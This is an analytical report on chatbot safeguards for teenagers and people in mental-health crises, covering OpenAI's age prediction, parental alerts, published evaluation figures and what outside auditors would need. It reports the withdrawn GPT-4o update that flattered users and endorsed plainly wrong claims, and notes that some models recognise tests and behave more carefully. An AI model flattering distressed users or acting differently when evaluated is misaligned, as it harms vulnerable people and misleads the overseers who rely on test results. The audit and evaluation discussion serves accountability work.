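By October 2025 OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes. The company had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and had introduced "safety summaries" to carry them between conversations. A separate model writes these short factual notes in rare high-risk situations, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

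OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations, but it did not give the rates before and after. If "improved by 50%" means the rate rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since no rate can exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, the older system failed at least a third of the May tests on long conversations, seven months after OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on a different set. Both sets were deliberately hard, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The gap shows how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations the company tests.

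The summaries can contain mistakes too. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could carry over into later conversations and make ChatGPT needlessly cautious or not cautious enough. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time, but did not specify in its announcement how long, or whether users can read and correct them.

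### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI can alert a parent about a teen only if the two have linked their accounts. Its other teen protections depend on the company knowing or guessing that a user is under 18.

Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teen version. For everyone else, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, based on the user's stated age, the age of the account, hours of activity, conversation topics and changes in usage over time. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal carries. Some signals are imperfect, since a chemistry teacher may ask about homework as often as a pupil does. When OpenAI is unsure or lacks information, it applies the teen settings.

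According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, predictions can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may lose it. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. An adult who chooses not to verify can keep using ChatGPT with the protections in place.

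OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction is not perfect, but gives no error rate there. The most specific public figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that at one point the system misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, about 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so the error could have affected millions. The number would be at most 12 million, because teenagers who give their true age get the protections whatever the model predicts. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof. The 12% figure is from earlier in the system's development and may be out of date.

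Nobody has published the matching figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in the teen version, but did not say how many. Defaulting to the teen version in doubtful cases protects more minors but also misclassifies more adults. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of 800 million adult users, it would put 8 million adults in the teen version. This tradeoff is reasonable if the mistake can be corrected quickly, so the appeal process is part of the safeguard. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore access. In late 2026 OpenAI warned on its help page that a fault was showing the verification option to people who could not use it.

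### ChatGPT for Teens and its rivals

OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Teens on both free and paid personal plans. The company expected it to be fully available in Australia on 8 September 2026, three weeks after the launch elsewhere, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

Many of the features described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) are for schoolwork, including quizzes, visual explanations and a Study Mode that guides students with questions instead of giving them the answer. If a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can direct them to Study Mode. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. Parents separately control Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT altogether.

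The content protections follow the Model Spec's under-18 rules. OpenAI says it aims to reduce exposure to harmful material, so some may still get through. A linked parent may be able to turn off one content filter, but the account's other teen protections stay in place. ChatGPT also warns teenagers before they upload private images, and OpenAI shows no ads on their accounts.

OpenAI also tried to make the chatbot seem less like a person. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) quoted Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that the model should not call itself a friend or suggest sentience, in addition to the rule against claiming feelings. Teenagers get more frequent break reminders, which tell them that they are talking to an AI and needn't hurry to reply. They can still choose the chatbot's voice and accent colours. These features are sensible for a tool that people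 use for both homework and company, but they require the same model to be warm enough to help a distressed 14-year-old without ever sounding like a friend.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by late November, leaving them more structured formats such as interactive stories. It combined its own age model with outside verification tools to decide who was under 18. The same month, Meta said it would let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their children discussed. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, while keeping its general assistant available to them.

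Google's approach was closer to OpenAI's. It opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023 with extra content restrictions. In 2025, Google began letting children under 13 use the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, through its parental-control service, Family Link. Parents could switch off that access, and Google said it would notify them when their child first used the chatbot.

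Checking that a company has removed a feature is much easier than checking that it has made the feature safe. A tester with a teen account can see within a minute whether Character.AI offers open-ended chat, while checking how ChatGPT behaves as a confidant takes thousands of messages. But a ban doesn't protect a 15-year-old whom the company mistakes for an adult. A teenager who loses a companion character may also turn to a general assistant, so companies that remove one kind of chat still need safeguards in the kinds they keep.

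### Privacy

These safeguards require software to examine private conversations, and sometimes staff to read them. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect that no person will read them. A teenager who learns that her messages could trigger an alert to her mother may stop mentioning suicide, or open another account with a false birth date. Her mother would then get no alert, and the teenager might also lose the protections of the teen version.

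Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. A boy whose father hits him may write about wanting to die, and his father may be the only person linked to the account. The boy can end the link, but ChatGPT will notify his father. OpenAI's published description of its alerts includes no separate procedure for this situation. In August 2025, the company said it was exploring a way for teenagers, with parental oversight, to name a trusted emergency contact. As of November 2026, it offered its Trusted Contact feature only to adults, and a linked teenager's alerts still went to the one linked parent or guardian.

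OpenAI replies that it shares as little as it can. Parents cannot read their children's chats, even after an alert or by asking customer support. People review self-harm and disordered-eating cases before an alert goes out. The company accepts that some alerts will be false, but argued at the launch of parental controls that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is convincing when a child's life may be at stake and the parent can help. It is weaker as a defence of privacy, because the fact that someone has talked about suicide is usually the most sensitive thing in the transcript. OpenAI's sample notice to a trusted contact states that the person "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern".

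Some adults whom ChatGPT had placed in the teen version objected that proving their age would invade their privacy, TechRadar reported. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or ID a user submits, only an age or date of birth, and that Persona, which runs the checks, deletes the images within seven days. This limits what a breach at OpenAI could expose, but users still have to trust Persona with their images.

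One ChatGPT setting allows OpenAI to use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, in an edition from about August 2026, listed the setting as off by default for teenagers with linked accounts. By November the company's help page listed it as on. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the setting or corrected the page, so parents who link accounts to get safety alerts should check the setting and may have to turn it off.

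## What companies measure and publish about themselves

OpenAI knows how many messages its classifiers flag, how many alerts its reviewers send and how its models answer people in distress, but everyone else depends on the results it releases. Chatbot companies publish most of their results in system cards, which Google calls model cards. OpenAI also keeps a web page of test scores and occasionally releases figures on how people use ChatGPT.

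### System cards, the hub and studies of real use

To produce a self-harm score for a system card, a company's staff collect difficult prompts or whole conversations about self-harm and have the new model answer them. A second model usually grades each answer against the company's policy, which makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, and the company publishes the share that passed. A high score therefore shows only that the chatbot followed that policy.

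Outside the few places with reporting laws, companies decide when to publish a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Google had not published it a week later. Google eventually published a six-page card, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that its information on safety tests was "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

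On 14 May 2025, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of model scores in four categories: disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and whether a model follows the right instruction when several conflict. System cards give scores at launch, but OpenAI said the hub would let it share them on an ongoing basis, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI planned to update the hub with "major model updates", Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*. This plan doesn't cover smaller changes to ChatGPT, which can matter just as much to users.

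Studies of real use can answer questions that pre-release tests cannot, if the company chooses informative figures. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about the typical teenager but is little help in judging the heaviest users, who are probably the ones to worry about. If 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT, as the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested, fewer than 2% could still mean up to 2 million people.

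According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI also said that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many conversations end within any given five minutes even without a reminder. To measure the effect, OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of the teenagers due to get one and compare how many in each group paused or left.

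### User safety in recent system cards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test how their models respond to vulnerable users, but they report the results so differently that readers cannot rank the companies from their model cards.

OpenAI publishes the widest range of measurements. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports separate tests for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and checked whether the model refused harmless requests, since a chatbot could score well on safety by refusing everything.

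The main tests use difficult examples from real conversations, especially ones that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI ran them on the model without the product's other safeguards, although it left the teen protections on for the under-18 tests. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, since a test that every model passes doesn't reveal any. OpenAI had already replaced an earlier set for that reason. But the company warns that its error rates do not represent how often the product fails in ordinary use, which parents would like to know.

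Anthropic has been more willing to report that a model got worse. Its cards include separate tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely fixed these by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The claude.ai system prompt again improved the model's behaviour.

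A fix in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app does not automatically protect people using a companion app that another company has built on Claude through the developer interface (API). In an earlier description of its suicide and self-harm tests, Anthropic said it ran them without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. Those results are more relevant to the companion app, while results with the prompt are more relevant to claude.ai. A card should include both sets of results and label them clearly.

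Google discloses less. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, which Google's expert teams had set, but does not give the thresholds. Google also reviewed the automated tests on which the model did worse and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That may be right, but outsiders would need to see examples to judge what Google considers egregious. The later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach.

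Shared tests make companies' results easier to compare. Several companies now use HealthBench, OpenAI's openly licensed set of health conversations, as the core of the health testing in their cards. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selected the 610 HealthBench conversations relevant to mental health and tested 20 models on them, using three AI judges from different companies. The leading models were statistically tied, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one company's model is better than another's. In September 2026 OpenAI released another open test, built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations about mental health.

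Companies can make mistakes even when they run a shared test. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The company recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice. Without access to the test runs, however, outsiders have to rely on the company to catch its own mistakes.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

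On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on ChatGPT users in distress. It estimated how common three kinds of conversation were and how much better its default model handled them after an update on 3 October.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
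| Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Automated compliance score on hard cases, before and after | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The rows come from different measurements, so combining their numbers can easily lead to conclusions that seem reasonable but are wrong. The second and third compare the new model with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The suicide figure in the first row counts only users with explicit signs of planning or intent.

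#### From percentages to people

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000, as the Australian Psychological Society calculated. OpenAI noted that some people showed signs of more than one problem, so adding the three groups together would overcount.

These are weekly figures, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people were in crisis every week, to over 60 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to narrow this range, and it did not separate teenagers from adults.

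The estimates depend heavily on how accurate OpenAI's detection is. In a hypothetical case where 0.15% of users were in crisis, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 0.23% of all users, over 50% more than the true share. A company can correct for such errors by having people check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly, but it did not give a margin of error or say whether it had made this correction.

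The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. To find out whether it made them better or worse, researchers would have to follow them over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

#### The 9% that did not comply

A 91% compliance score on suicide and self-harm means the model failed 9% of the test cases. OpenAI selected those cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. Applying the 9% rate to 1.2 million people gives 108,000 people whom ChatGPT failed each week, which is therefore probably an overestimate.

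However, the chance that a person in crisis gets at least one bad reply could be higher than 9%, because a long conversation contains many replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, someone who received 50 would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would change that figure. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by reporting the share of conversations that contain a failure, as well as the share of replies that fail.

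It would also help to know how serious the failures were. A single compliance percentage could count a reply that omits a helpline the same as one that explains a method of suicide.

OpenAI's post described results of 92% for mental health and 97% for emotional reliance as compliance with its "desired behaviors". The more technical *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives what appear to be the same results, 0.926 and 0.976, as measures of whether the model avoided producing content that OpenAI's policies disallow. That is a lower standard, since a chatbot could meet it with a cold or useless reply.

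The addendum has two self-harm tests. The August model scored 87% and 81% on them, compared with 77% in the post, so it failed between 13% and 23% of the hard cases, depending on the test. OpenAI did not explain how the three scores relate.

The largest improvement, from 27% to 92% on signs of psychosis or mania, may overstate the model's progress. OpenAI built that test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. It also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The new model may well be much better at these conversations, but some of the gain could come from learning habits that score well on the test.

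#### A 65% reduction from what?

OpenAI estimated that, in real use, replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its standards became 65% less common. It did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how common these replies still are. The reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

There may be an innocent reason for this. Estimating the starting rate depends on detecting rare conversations, so the company might be more confident in the trend than in the rate itself. But in that case it could publish a range for the rate.

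#### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Their ratings are a valuable check on the automated tests, which use a model to grade replies. But this comparison also lacks a baseline, because OpenAI did not say how many of GPT-4o's replies the clinicians rated as undesired.

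The clinicians whom OpenAI called independent belonged to a network that the company had organised. Members also wrote ideal replies and advised the company on its approach, and some did more than one of these jobs. OpenAI does not say in the post whether the raters knew which model had written each reply. In an outside study, the raters would not have helped shape the replies and would not know which model wrote each one.

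The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each rejected half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% to 77% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the result would be much less impressive.

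Such disagreement also makes a compliance score depend on the judge. Suppose one clinician approves 91 of 100 replies and another agrees with her on 74. Of the 26 they disagree on, he approved at most the nine that she rejected, so he must have rejected at least 17 that she approved. He therefore approved no more than 83 in total, and the same chatbot can score 91% with one competent judge and 83% or less with another. Clinicians should disagree about some of these conversations, because good therapists do, but a company ought to report how much its score changes with the judge.

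#### Whether the figures have been updated

OpenAI does not appear to have published new prevalence estimates since October 2025, although ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users. Both the users and the model have changed, so there is no good reason to assume that the old rate of 0.15% still holds. If it did, it would equal 1.5 million people out of a billion weekly users.

In the October post, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models, and it kept this disclosure promise at least for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It included both subjects in the GPT-5.1 system card two weeks later, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025). It then reported higher scores for GPT-5.2 on both subjects and on self-harm, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger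 safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*.

Those results are harder to compare over time because definitions, graders and test cases all change. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be directly comparable, and in the Astra card it gave a similar warning about scores from earlier cards. The company partly addresses this by running older models on the current test and publishing the scores side by side. This supports a comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show whether people in crisis are getting better replies than they were a year ago.

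### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

All these tests check for faults that somebody anticipated. OpenAI had no specific test for the fault in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in spring 2025.

The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People complained online within days. Many shared examples of the model praising things that were plainly wrong, including one involving the killing of animals, according to 이's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a seminar presentation at Seoul National University. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 28 April and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

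In that explanation, OpenAI said that before release it had run automated tests of ability and safety, asked experts to try the model in conversation, and given the update to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the positive signals from users and launched anyway, which it later said was the wrong call.

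The company had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It traced the fault to several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal weakened another that had limited the flattery. Because people often like being agreed with, the trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem and may have hidden it.

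OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the quantitative results were good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. These changes were sensible, though mostly promises about process. In August the company still listed sycophancy among the safety areas it was working to improve.

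The safety evaluations hub opened less than two weeks after OpenAI's explanation, while the company was facing criticism of its testing. None of the hub's four original categories measured flattery, so a similar page in April could have shown good scores for a model that OpenAI was about to withdraw.

This fault can harm someone in a mental health crisis. A chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm the person's belief that the neighbours are listening through the walls, or that their family would be better off if they were gone. A test that checks only for forbidden content could miss much of this, because each reply may sound supportive and break no explicit rule.

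### The minimum for a useful self-report

A self-report doesn't need to be long to be useful. It needs a denominator, a definition, a baseline, a model version, a measure of uncertainty and a date for the next report. OpenAI's October 2025 post had some of these:

| Element | What OpenAI published | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Shares of weekly users and of messages | The totals, with teenagers counted separately |
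| Definition | Short descriptions, such as "potential suicidal planning or intent" | The full guide for raters, with borderline examples |
| Baseline | The names of the older models it used for comparison | How often their replies failed |
| Model version | The default model as updated on 3 October | The share of these conversations that other models handled |
| Uncertainty | General warnings and the clinicians' rate of agreement | Margins of error and the detection system's error rates |
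| Repeat date | A warning that later figures might not be comparable | A date |

With those gaps filled, a company could write something like this (the numbers are invented):

> In the week of 2 March 2027, 0.14% of 90 million users registered as aged 13 to 17 showed explicit signs of suicidal intent (95% interval: 0.11% to 0.17%). Clinicians reviewed a random sample of these conversations and found at least one seriously unsafe reply in 2.1% (1.5% to 2.9%), compared with 3.4% in September. The default model was version X throughout. We will repeat this measurement in September 2027.

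A parent could understand most of that, and a researcher could ask precise questions about the rest. It also reveals nothing about individual conversations, so privacy is not a good reason to withhold it. Companies have more reason to worry about bad press, since a firm that reports a 2.1% failure rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. That disadvantage would mostly disappear if every company reported on the same dates.

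A fixed date also stops a company from reporting only when the news is good. Definitions will have to change as people learn more about these conversations. When a definition changes, the company can apply the old and new versions to the same week of messages and publish both results, so readers can tell a change in the chatbot from a change in how the company counts.

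## What an auditor would need to see

Readers of even a careful self-report have to trust the company's own counting. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Character.AI and Replika did not sign. Each signatory is to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the findings. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

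The accord does not define who may conduct the audits or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules about who qualifies.

ChatGPT's parental alerts are a good example of what a serious audit would involve. Most parents would probably summarize OpenAI's promise as "parents are notified when a teenager is at serious risk". Checking even this one promise requires records that OpenAI has not published.

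### The parts of an audit

An audit begins with criteria for success and failure, set in advance. The auditor then collects evidence and compares it with the criteria. The auditor has to be independent of the company, or readers will reasonably wonder whether a bad result would have been published. The report should give the conclusion, the reasons for it, anything the auditor left out, and the auditor's level of confidence. Readers also need to know how deep the examination went, because someone who read a company's documents for two weeks and someone who checked its records for a year could both honestly write "we found no serious problems".

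*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company. An auditor could verify that OpenAI sends the alerts it describes and evaluate whether they come early enough to help. If OpenAI promised very little, it could do well on verification and badly on evaluation. Under the paper's definition, an audit of a leading AI company also requires deep access to non-public information. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT would therefore not qualify as an audit, although the institute had criteria and published its conclusions.

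People often use "audit" to mean red-teaming, benchmarking or certification. In red-teaming, testers try to make a chatbot fail in any way they can think of. They might discover that a teenager who writes in slang never triggers an alert, which is useful to know but doesn't give a failure rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, useful for comparing models on those questions. An auditor can use both red-teaming and benchmark results as evidence. Certification is a formal statement that a company or product met a standard, often based on an audit, but parents can't tell from a certification badge what the auditor examined.

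### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets them see. For each kind of access, the table gives one claim an auditor could check and one they could not.

| Access | Claim an auditor could check | Claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | An alert can reach a linked parent | Most teenagers at serious risk trigger one |
| API | The underlying model answers messages about suicide carefully | The consumer app alerts parents |
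| Test accounts with known settings | The same message triggers an alert on new and old accounts | Real teenagers, who write differently from testers, get the same protection |
| Classifier thresholds and alert logs | Alerts go out within an hour of a flag | The classifier flags the teenagers it should |
| Samples of real conversations | The system catches a given share of teenagers at risk | Managers did not know about the ones it missed |
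| Internal documents and staff | Reviewers have clear rules, and managers responded to bad results | The chatbot behaves as the documents describe |
| Model weights | The model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising a test | Parents receive their alerts |

Companies closely guard model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights are almost useless for auditing this promise, because separate classifiers, reviewers and messaging software produce the alert. An auditor would learn more from the logs alone than from the weights alone.

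Brundage and colleagues warn that "special treatment" would undermine a check of how a platform handles its users. If OpenAI knows which test accounts belong to the auditor, its staff could watch them more closely than a real family's. The auditor could avoid this by registering accounts as a family would and asking OpenAI for the accounts' settings only after the test. Every realistic test also takes reviewers' time away from real teenagers, which limits how many fake crises an auditor should create.

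*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a tester who can only send messages and read replies may miss unusual failures. With full access to the model's internal workings, an auditor can attack it more effectively, study the mechanisms behind bad behaviour and use further training to bring out harmful abilities that normally stay hidden. An audit of parental alerts would depend mainly on what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, data and details of how the company deployed the system.

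*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they show how the system actually behaves, are easy for auditors to repeat, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that such access is not sufficient.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators still often get limited access, limited information and little time. Black-box tests also provide weaker evidence than they once did, because some newer models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern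 is reasonable. A chatbot that recognises that a tester is posing as a teenager might be more careful than it would be with a real teenager.

### The records behind one alert

When its new accounts triggered no alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Several explanations are consistent with what outsiders can see. The classifier may have scored the messages too low, or reviewers may have dismissed them, perhaps because they looked like tests. OpenAI may also have sent alerts that never arrived. An auditor could probably settle much of this by looking up those accounts in OpenAI's logs.

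The auditor would first need OpenAI's working definition of "serious risk", because its public wording has varied. When OpenAI launched the feature in September 2025, it wrote that it "will contact parents" if there are "signs of acute distress". A month later, it wrote that parents "may be notified" in rare cases of "possible signs of serious self harm". By November 2026, OpenAI's help page described the trigger as a "serious self-harm concern" identified by reviewers. A teenager could show acute distress without any sign of self-harm, and "will" is a stronger promise than "may". The auditor could see which version OpenAI applies from the instructions its reviewers follow, which would ideally include borderline examples.

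An auditor would also need the classifier's scores for messages from linked teenagers, including scores below the threshold, and the threshold in use at the time. If OpenAI kept only flagged messages, nobody could later study the ones the classifier missed.

The auditor also needs the reviewers' decisions, especially their decisions to dismiss cases. Independent clinicians could read a mix of dismissed and confirmed cases without knowing what the reviewers had decided. If the clinicians would have alerted the parents in many of the dismissed cases, the problem is in the review, and a better classifier won't fix it.

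Delivery logs should record when the teenager wrote the message, when the system flagged it, when a reviewer decided and when the alert reached the parent's phone or inbox. A log that records only when the alert was sent would miss cases where a text went to an old phone number and never reached the parent.

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of linked teenagers in crisis, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 95% of the alerts arrive. The parents of about 77% of linked teenagers in crisis would receive an alert. If only one teenager in ten had a linked parent, and those teenagers were no more likely than others to be in crisis, alerts would reach the parents of about 8% of all teenagers in crisis. An auditor should report both figures, the first for parents who have linked their accounts and the second for legislators deciding whether alerts are enough.

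#### Looking for the missed cases

The hardest evidence to get concerns teenagers in crisis whom the classifier never flagged, because they are extremely rare among ordinary conversations. In the earlier illustration of a million users, the classifier caught 1,350 people in crisis and missed 150, who were among about 989,000 unflagged accounts. That is roughly one in 6,600, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain only one or two of them.

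It helps to sample more heavily where missed cases are likely. Suppose 20,000 accounts scored just below the threshold and included 100 of the 150 missed cases. An auditor who read one in ten would find about 10 cases and estimate 100 in the whole group. Reading 8,000 of the other 969,000 accounts would probably turn up none, but that result would still be consistent with as many as 360 missed cases among the 969,000. The auditor could then say only that the classifier caught between about 74% and 93% of people in crisis, and the full range would be wider because the estimate of 100 is also uncertain.

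Reading more conversations would narrow the range. The auditor could also build a separate classifier to search for cases that OpenAI's tends to miss, or start from known emergencies and check whether an alert went out. Each missing alert would be worth investigating, even though known emergencies are not a random sample. The auditor must also have an agreed way to get help immediately for any teenager who seems to be in danger now.

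### Version records

All this evidence describes ChatGPT as it was on particular dates. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI's help page listed two reasons for an alert: a serious self-harm concern, and a ban for conversations relating to violence. By late November the list also included disordered eating and, in a gradual rollout, conversations that ChatGPT had ended or accounts it had temporarily suspended over concerns about violence. Failing to send an alert about disordered eating would not have broken any promise on that page in July, but it might have by late November.

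Parents would struggle to reconstruct this history because both copies of the page give only a relative date, "Updated: 3 days ago" or "Updated: 2 days ago", and don't list changes. A public change log could fix this with little effort by giving the date of each change and a sentence on what it means for families.

An auditor needs a more detailed private record. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model, such as a new filter threshold, that make earlier findings out of date. They point out that a company may make such a change for only some users or at certain times of day. The record should therefore show which model, instructions, classifier, threshold and reviewer guidelines applied to a particular account at a particular moment. Otherwise an auditor investigating a missing alert from March may test a later system instead of the one that failed.

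The company could also prove that it had not rewritten the record later. Each day it would send the auditor a hash, a short code calculated from that day's file. Changing even one character in the file produces a different hash, so the auditor could detect a change without having kept a copy.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change. A new self-harm classifier should clearly trigger a fresh check, and a new colour scheme should not. There is no agreed rule for the cases in between. The methods may struggle to keep pace in any case, since AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

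### Examining private conversations

To find missed cases, a person or a program has to examine what teenagers wrote in confidence. The least intrusive method is for the company to give the auditor only aggregate totals. But those totals depend on the company's own labels, so the count of people at risk would omit any teenager its classifier missed. The auditor could instead write analysis software that runs on the company's servers and releases only the results. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using PySyft software and secure hardware, though so far only on small systems outside ordinary service.

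Some judgements require people to read the messages. Software can first remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but "my dad coaches the swim team" could still identify a girl to people in her town. If the software removes too much, it may delete the detail that made the message alarming. For more protection, auditors can read the messages in a secure room on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and take no copies away. Companies already use such arrangements when they examine each other's accounts before a merger.

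The auditor must also be able to keep its test material private from the company, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). If OpenAI could see the test messages in advance, it could fix the chatbot's responses to those messages without fixing its responses to similar ones.

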